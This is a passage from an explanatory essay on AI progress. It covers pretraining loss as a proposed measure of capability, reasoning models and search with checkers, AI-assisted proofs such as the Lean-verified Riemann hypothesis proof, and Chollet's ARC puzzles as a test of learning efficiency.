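| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
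| Models of 2026 | below 0.80 | over 45% | Transformative results in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model used on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Many "groundbreaking" solutions |
| Expected later | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

He adds that GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently and that GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt. Both had set their records on older collections of text. He left them out of the series because they had been trained on too little code for a fair comparison.

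OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model at 0.76, by Pachocki's account, solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks something similar could happen as soon as 2027 in research on pretraining, the next-token stage of training. He therefore proposes that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, that none would cross until people can better understand and monitor what the models do.

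Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Companies train on different data and test on different text, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made outside pretraining. Letting a model reason in steps before it answers greatly increases its abilities and leaves its loss unchanged.
- Nobody knows where the floor is. Near the floor, a small fall in loss may go with a large gain in ability.

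The last weakness makes the figures harder to interpret than the table suggests. Going from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the avoidable error if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, but two-fifths if the floor is 0.70. The theory is also hard to refute if both large and small falls in error can accompany large gains in ability.

Pachocki stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The pairing of losses with abilities was therefore made afterward, from a handful of models. Almost anything that changed steadily between 2022 and 2026 would line up with the same list of abilities. A stronger test would be to predict the loss at which a specific new ability will appear, then check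 whether it does. Pachocki gives a range of losses, 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know which abilities will appear there.

### More ability at the same loss

Anyone who equates loss with intelligence will find it hard to explain the progress from GPT-4 to the models of 2026. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the newer model could do far more. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

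Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point from the other side of the industry. Kaplan, whose team had published the scaling laws of 2020, is now Anthropic's chief science officer, and he answered Pachocki in December 2026 by releasing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines results from many tests:

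| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without the reasoning training, has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in ability. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140 in ability.

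The table also contains some evidence that loss matters. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. This is a comparison of only two models, but it is consistent with the idea that loss measures one part of ability and later training adds another.

Pachocki explains the flat years by arguing that pretraining creates latent abilities, which later training draws out. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps, and OpenAI then trained models specifically to do so. If he is right, the company spent nearly three years learning to use abilities that a base model of GPT-4's quality already had. But an ability can be identified as latent only after someone has drawn it out, so nobody could tell from the loss at GPT-4's level how much ability was there.

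Outside measures confirm that ability grew faster while the loss stayed flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, finds that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, with each company's rate roughly doubling once. The pseudonymous author suspects that each change came when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning.

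The loss also stayed flat because companies were not scaling up pretraining as they had before. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, press reports by December 2024 said that all three leading companies were disappointed with their largest training runs. Many people found GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, underwhelming. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, because OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model.

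*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, attributes the pause in scaling to cost, whereas headlines announced that scaling was dead. Continuing the earlier trend would have required about 10^27 operations to train GPT-5. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would take at least 200,000, and probably more, of the roughly 500,000 processors OpenAI had at the start of 2025, for months. OpenAI also needed those processors to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason offered more improvement for less money.

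The episode counts against the narrow claim that general intelligence requires only predicting text at larger scale, but not against the continuum view as a whole, which leaves open what kind of compute has to grow. The figures for 2026 soon suggested that those who announced the end of scaling had mistaken a pause in spending for a limit of the method.

### The steep fall in 2026

METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, analyzed OpenAI's data a few days after it appeared. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published models, leaving out one that OpenAI had not released. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

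Sevenfold probably overstates the speedup, because the earlier line averages a large step and a long plateau. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most about a year apart, and then hardly moved until 2025. The pace of 2026 is at most about twice the pace of that step. The data fit a return to rapid progress after a pause at least as well as a new kind of progress.

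The way loss is measured may also explain part of the curve's shape. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not be adjusted for this. If the new method needs 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A loss of 0.904 on the new tokens would then equal about 0.86 on the old ones, and the model would have improved despite the apparent plateau. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI concedes the held-out text is small.

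If the acceleration is real, it may have several causes. Pachocki credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent automation, although AI systems had made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Better training text may also have contributed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text improved the models as much as multiplying the compute by 12, and newer methods as much as multiplying it by 3.7. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favored whichever model had trained on similar text. The same problem could affect OpenAI's series, since a model trained on more code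 will predict the company's code better even if it has improved at little else.

Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, a tiny fraction of what companies use, so their ratio may not hold at full scale. Still, their result makes it risky to credit every fall in loss to compute. People chose and filtered the better text, the kind of human work Rodney Brooks wanted to count when he answered "The Bitter Lesson". IT之家 also reports Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, less than a tenth of what the old trend would have required for GPT-5.

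Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. This would help show whether OpenAI had used more compute or had learned to get more from the compute it used. Losses on several kinds of text would also help, because OpenAI's series would look much the same whether a model had improved only at code or had made the broad improvement that the continuum view predicts.

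### What researchers expect from scaling

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

The result shows that the difference view, or something near it, was not unusual among researchers. Any further conclusion depends on what respondents meant by "current approaches". Someone who expected success from larger base models combined with reinforcement learning might have answered either way. The respondents also had little access to the companies' internal measurements. They may think differently now, since they answered before the 2026 fall in loss and the mathematical results that Pachocki describes.

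Other large surveys have asked a different question, when AGI will arrive, and the answers have been unstable. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also find that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

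## Search joined to language models, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's base-model loss changed little from GPT-4o to o3, but the company's models became much better at mathematics and programming, mainly because they began writing out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. These reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning which steps to write. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

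### Training on answers a program can check

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it must complete "17 × 24 =" immediately, it must do the multiplication in a single pass through the network. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, only an addition remains. The written steps act as working memory, and a longer solution lets the model do more calculation on a hard problem.

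Companies train models to do this by giving them problems with known answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers against the answer key or, for programming problems, runs the code on a set of tests, so nobody has to mark the individual steps. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight attempts are right, for an average of 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which they beat the average. It makes the tokens in the other six slightly less likely, because those attempts fell short by 0.25.

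DeepSeek tried this on a base model without first showing it any worked solutions. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students. Its solutions grew longer, and it rechecked earlier steps more often.

If all eight attempts fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from them, so the problems must be hard but solvable some of the time. An attempt that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning earns the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

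### Longer attempts and repeated attempts

Reasoning models can use test-time compute in two ways. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call it sequential scaling when a model reasons for longer within one attempt, and parallel scaling when it makes many separate attempts and something chooses among them. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave results for repeated attempts at the 2024 AIME:

| Model and way of choosing the answer | Attempts per problem | Average score |
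|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 12% |
| o1 | 1 | 74% |
| o1, most common answer | 64 | 83% |
| o1, answer rated best by a learned scoring rule | 1,000 | 93% |

Going from one attempt to 64 added nine points. As with chess ratings, steady gains required exponentially more compute.

The method resembles AlphaGo's in that one part generates options and another evaluates them. Training and search can also partly replace each other, as in Jones's experiments with Hex, because a better-trained model needs fewer attempts. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare models that write and check their own reasoning to AlphaGo Zero, which used a single network for both jobs. They think repeated attempts seldom justified the extra computation with earlier language models, because the attempts were too poor and the typical tasks were about as hard to check as to do.

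A chess position offers about 35 moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Chess programs can also score a position halfway through a game, but nobody has an equally dependable way to score a half-finished argument. DeepSeek's researchers tried Monte Carlo tree search and gave it up for these reasons. Most reasoning models therefore write one long text, in which they may abandon an approach and start another, instead of building an explicit tree. A game program can also get endless opponents and results by playing itself, but a reasoning model needs a person or program to supply problems and check the answers.

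### What a checker adds

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try. The chance that 500 tries all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. If a perfect checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, the system succeeds about 99.3 percent of the time. If the system instead picks one of the 500 answers at random, it succeeds 1 percent of the time, the same as with a single try.

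A slightly unreliable checker removes much of the benefit of repeated tries. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. If 500 tries produce, on average, five correct answers and 495 wrong ones, the checker accepts the five correct answers and about five wrong ones. An accepted answer is right only about half the time, and making 5,000 tries doesn't change that proportion. Choosing the most common answer also fails if the model makes one mistake more often than it finds the solution.

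Bradley Brown and colleagues found this pattern in real models in "Large Language Monkeys" (2024). On a set of software repair problems whose solutions could be checked by running tests, one model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt per problem and 56 percent with 250. On mathematics problems, small models produced at least one correct answer to more than 95 percent of the questions when given 10,000 attempts at each. But when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by a learned scoring rule, accuracy stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

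### Whether the training adds abilities

If a base model already solves a problem once in 100 tries, reinforcement learning may only make the successful line of reasoning more common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. It counted a problem as solved if any of many attempts was right.

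The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. A smaller pair had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. The trained model solved 19, and the base model solved those 19 and four more.

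Training can raise a model's success rate on a single try but reduce the number of problems it solves over many tries. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1 percent of tries, and training raises its success rate to 60 percent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate on a single try rises from 1 percent to 30 percent. But in 500 tries at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only one.

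Yue and colleagues also found that the base models were already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. They concluded that the base model limited what the six training methods they compared could achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in June 2025 that a model can reach a correct final answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. When they counted only correct answers whose reasoning another language model also judged correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This weakens the original result but doesn't refute it, because Yue's team had read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest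 problems and found valid reasoning in most cases, and the judging model could have misjudged some of the reasoning.

At NVIDIA, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer, more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed every time. It improved most where the starting model had been weakest and only slightly where that model was already good. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports the same side of the dispute, using a curriculum, which orders the training problems. Easier problems can give a model the first successes it needs to start learning.

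Another experiment supported Yue's interpretation for at least one family of models. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from abilities or habits the model already had. Models from other families gained little from random rewards, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that relied on Alibaba's models.

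The dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow. A base model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. But if training makes a solution appear in one of every two attempts instead of one in a billion, the model has, for practical purposes, gained a new ability. AlphaZero started from random play, which could also eventually produce any champion's game, and people still credit its training with adding ability. The evidence from 2025 suggests that short training on small models mostly makes existing solutions more common, and that longer training can sometimes go further. It doesn't show the limit for the far larger models that companies train for much longer.

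### Problems with answers that mathematicians already knew

Mathematics is the best place to see what search and checking can do together. Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests models on original problems with final answers, usually numbers, that a program can check against a key. The hardest problems, Tier 4, are research-level and can take specialists weeks. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5 percent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

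The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys can lower a model's score, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong keys, and the best model of 2025 had solved all of those correctly, its corrected score would have been only about 47 percent.

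OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, so results on the problems Epoch kept private deserve more weight. A model is graded only on its final answer, which it may get right without being able to prove it. Since the problem writers already knew the answers, a perfect score would not show that a model can discover anything new.

### Unsolved problems

An early claim that a language model had solved open mathematical problems was wrong. Thomas Bloom's website collects the more than 1,000 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

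The next month, the company Harmonic said that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 in six hours. A proof checker confirmed that the argument was valid, but it could not check whether the theorem was the one mathematicians cared about. Aristotle had proved an easier version. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) recounts that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem, and without that condition the result follows easily from a known theorem.

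The checker in most of these cases is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments in a form that a computer can verify step by step. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the checking. Lean can check parts of a proof before the whole is finished, which makes it more useful for search than an answer key. Suppose a plan divides a proof into 100 smaller results, and a model proves each one once in ten tries. If only complete proofs are checked, the model succeeds once in 10^100 tries. If Lean checks each part and the model repeats only the parts that failed, it needs about 1,000 tries. However, Lean does not supply the plan, and a valid step may not help complete the proof.

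In September 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The equations are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released related results on the same day. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote its full result in Lean, while Buckmaster and Alpöge held back one result because the Lean check had not finished. By November many people considered OpenAI's result credible, but it had no formal recognition, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

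Buckmaster also said OpenAI had reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge were already following. If so, the result is weaker evidence that the agents could find a plan on their own. OpenAI denied any wrongdoing. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites the Guardian's figures, which put the search at $15 million and 10,000 AI systems.

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind that result. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The manuscripts therefore should not be counted as 722 theorems. One concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

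### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are related to the distribution of the prime numbers. It says that every zero, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one could never prove the hypothesis. Searching for a proof means going through possible arguments instead of cases, unlike checkers, which Schaeffer's team solved by working through positions.

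On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model, after about six weeks of work. It consisted of roughly 17 million lines of Lean. People outside the company compiled and checked it within a day, and they looked for more than faulty steps:

| What might have been wrong | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| The theorem might be an easier one, as with Erdős problem 124 | Two comparison tools matched it to the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics |
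| The proof might assume something unproved | The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| A bug in Lean might let a false step through | Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof |
| Code hidden in the files might interfere with the checking | The checkers also accepted an exported copy that could not run any code |
| The exported copy might not match the original | A rebuild on an isolated computer reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes |

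Most of these details come from the public record that Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept of his checks and from a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes the comparison with Mathlib, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the exported copy, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the rebuild. The definition in Mathlib is older than the proof, and Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported on it. According to the part of the joint statement reproduced in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary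 set theory is sound.

These checks are very strong evidence that the proof is correct. They also cover a generalized version for a family of related functions, though not the broadest form of the conjecture. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis follows immediately, so it no longer depends on OpenAI's manuscript. The Clay Institute had not recognized the proof by early December. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

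Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says Alpöge was joking when he said a written version ran to 250,000 pages, a figure many newspapers repeated. The original length was therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the proof required.

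### What the person and the machine each contributed

Alpöge started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's proof used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge said in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credited Claude with the crucial steps near the end and admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts. The general plan came at least partly from Alpöge, an unusually good mathematician. Claude had earlier tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it produced a smaller result about the zeta function, which Anthropic's own mathematicians examined.

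Critics of learning from data often say that it can only recombine what people have written. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found some support for this in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, which used many ideas that people had "toyed with" but had not combined. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that his first impression of the Riemann proof was that it was completely different. Mathematicians will need to understand the proof before they can say how much of it is new. Rubinstein's explanation was 265 pages long in late November and still lacked several steps. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao of UCLA as complaining that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically".

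Tao's complaint is about what people have learned, so it doesn't diminish what the machine did. The result also came much sooner than he expected. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he suggested in October that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, and until recently some forecasters expected it to remain unsolved until 2035.

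Sutherland had once said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet." After checking the proof, he said that building "a machine that can think" was perhaps the proof's most important step. Deep Blue's example is a reason not to infer general intelligence from success on one hard problem. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng making a similar point by comparing the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest. But Claude, unlike Deep Blue, has many other uses, so its success is harder to dismiss as that of a narrow machine. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* still leaves open the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and struggle to plan a wedding.

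### Research without an answer key

A direct test of that possibility requires a task as intellectually demanding as mathematics but without an easy way to check the result. Kirgis and colleagues came close to such a test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

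The split between engineering and research is consistent with the calculation about checkers. An agent can test whether its code runs and keep trying until it does. No program can check whether an experiment answers the question or whether the answer is interesting, so neither training nor repeated attempts can easily improve the agent's judgment. Making 500 attempts would not help much unless someone read all 500 papers, which would take one expert about a year of full-time work at four hours per paper.

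Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The judges had worked on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also used models from several months before the Riemann proof. Above all, Kirgis's team reported how its chosen cases turned out, while companies choose which mathematical successes to announce. A list of solved problems does not give a success rate, so the contrast between mathematics and open-ended research may be smaller than it appears from these results.

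## The ARC puzzles as a test of learning, 2019 to 2026

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show what a trained system can do, but most definitions of AGI also require a system to learn tasks that nobody prepared it for. The best-known test of this ability is ARC, a collection of colored-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. He designed it because he thought earlier measures of machine intelligence tested skill at particular tasks rather than the ability to learn new ones.

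### Performance across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns it into a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

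K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32 and one with a 15-bit program has a weight of 1/32,768. Simple environments get more weight because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

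Specialized agents score poorly on this measure. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, playing chess perfectly would add at most 2^−1000 to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) estimated the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by testing agents on randomly generated programs, but acknowledged that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

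### How designers can buy skill

Legg and Hutter's formula measures the reward an agent earns, whatever the source of its ability. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that designers can give a program any level of skill at a known task by writing the solution into it, as Deep Blue's engineers largely did, or by supplying unlimited training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and in any new situation copy the action from the most similar one. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but it would be no use in a different game.

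Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked somewhat like this. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

He also had an explanation for the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. This inference fails for a machine whose designers supplied the skill. Deep Blue's engineers showed intelligence by working out how to build a chess program, but the program was only the product of their work.

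Chollet agreed with the continuum view that general intelligence comes in degrees. He disagreed that winning at one game after another brings it closer.

### Skill per unit of experience

Chollet's alternative is to measure how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skill. Leaving out some weighting, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

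and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. He defines the last three terms by comparison with the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program already present in the system before it starts to practise. Experience is the relevant new information that practice supplies, and a slow learner that needs the same information repeatedly has to count it each time. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one combines the system's initial state with the simplest program that handles all the practice examples.

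With invented numbers, three systems that reach the same skill can get very different scores:

| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Chollet's formula also depends on shortest programs, so nobody can compute it either. Even roughly estimating a language model's priors would be hard, because someone would have to decide how much of its training text bears on the task. Chollet called measuring prior knowledge generally impractical and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors.

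The formula also leaves out computation. A system that learns a rule from three examples gets the same credit whether it considers ten possible rules or ten billion. Chollet mentioned that computing efficiency could be added, but he thought efficient use of information mattered more for research at the time.

### What an ARC puzzle looks like

An ARC puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce the output exactly. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors, usually written as digits. The following one-row example is adapted from *Impact of Noise on LLM-Models Performance in Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025):

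| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 8 0 0 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 8 2 2 2 2 8 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 8 0 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 8 2 2 2 8 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 0 8 0 0 | ? |

The rule is to fill the space between the two 8s with 2s, so the answer is 0 0 0 8 2 2 2 2 2 8 0 0. The first example also fits the rule "write four 2s after the first 8", but the second example doesn't.

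Most real puzzles are harder. In one, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the solver must find the shape that appears most often. Chollet tried to design the puzzles to require only knowledge that people have from a very early age, such as what counts as an object, small numbers and basic geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, and he kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could prepare for them. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle.

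Chollet speculated that a program able to solve ARC as well as people do could learn many other human tasks from a few demonstrations. He admitted this might be entirely wrong if programs could solve ARC through shortcuts, and he planned a public contest to find out.

### The 2020 contest

Johan Wind won the 2020 contest, which was held on Kaggle, a website for programming competitions. His program solved about a fifth of the secret puzzles but learned almost nothing. After studying many of the public puzzles, he wrote 142 simple grid operations, such as cutting out an object or reflecting the grid. The program then tried combinations of these operations until it found some that turned each example input into its output.

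With 142 operations, there are about 2.9 million sequences of three and 407 million of four. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by 142, so faster computers alone would have extended the search only slightly.

Wind had "bought" skill, in Chollet's sense, by building his own knowledge of the puzzles into his program. Together, the contest entries solved 49 percent of the secret puzzles, so methods like his could solve about half the test. A middling score was therefore poor evidence of general learning ability. No entry solved the other half, and the large language models of the time did even worse than Wind's program. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and GPT-4o solved about 5 percent in 2024, after years of growth in models and training text.

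The same GPT-4o did much better when Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, combined it with search in June 2024. He had it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. This method solved about half of a public set of puzzles.

### o3 and the price of a solution

In December 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that now runs the tests, worked with OpenAI to evaluate an early version of o3, a reasoning model. On 100 puzzles that were not public, it scored far above any earlier system:

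| Attempts per puzzle | Score | First estimate of cost per puzzle | Estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $20 | $200 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | about $3,000 | about $30,000 |

ARC Prize raised its cost estimates after OpenAI published the price of a comparable model. The second setting used about 172 times as much compute as the first and scored 12 points higher.

The result is harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it counts as experience in Chollet's formula. In addition, the o3 that customers received in April 2025 used less compute and scored 53 percent at its medium setting. Still, o3's result was better evidence of general ability than Wind's, because nobody had written grid operations for o3 and it could also do mathematics and write software.

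The cost soon fell, and by early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98 percent of the puzzles for about $0.52 each. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that one system can be more than a thousand times as efficient as another with similar accuracy.

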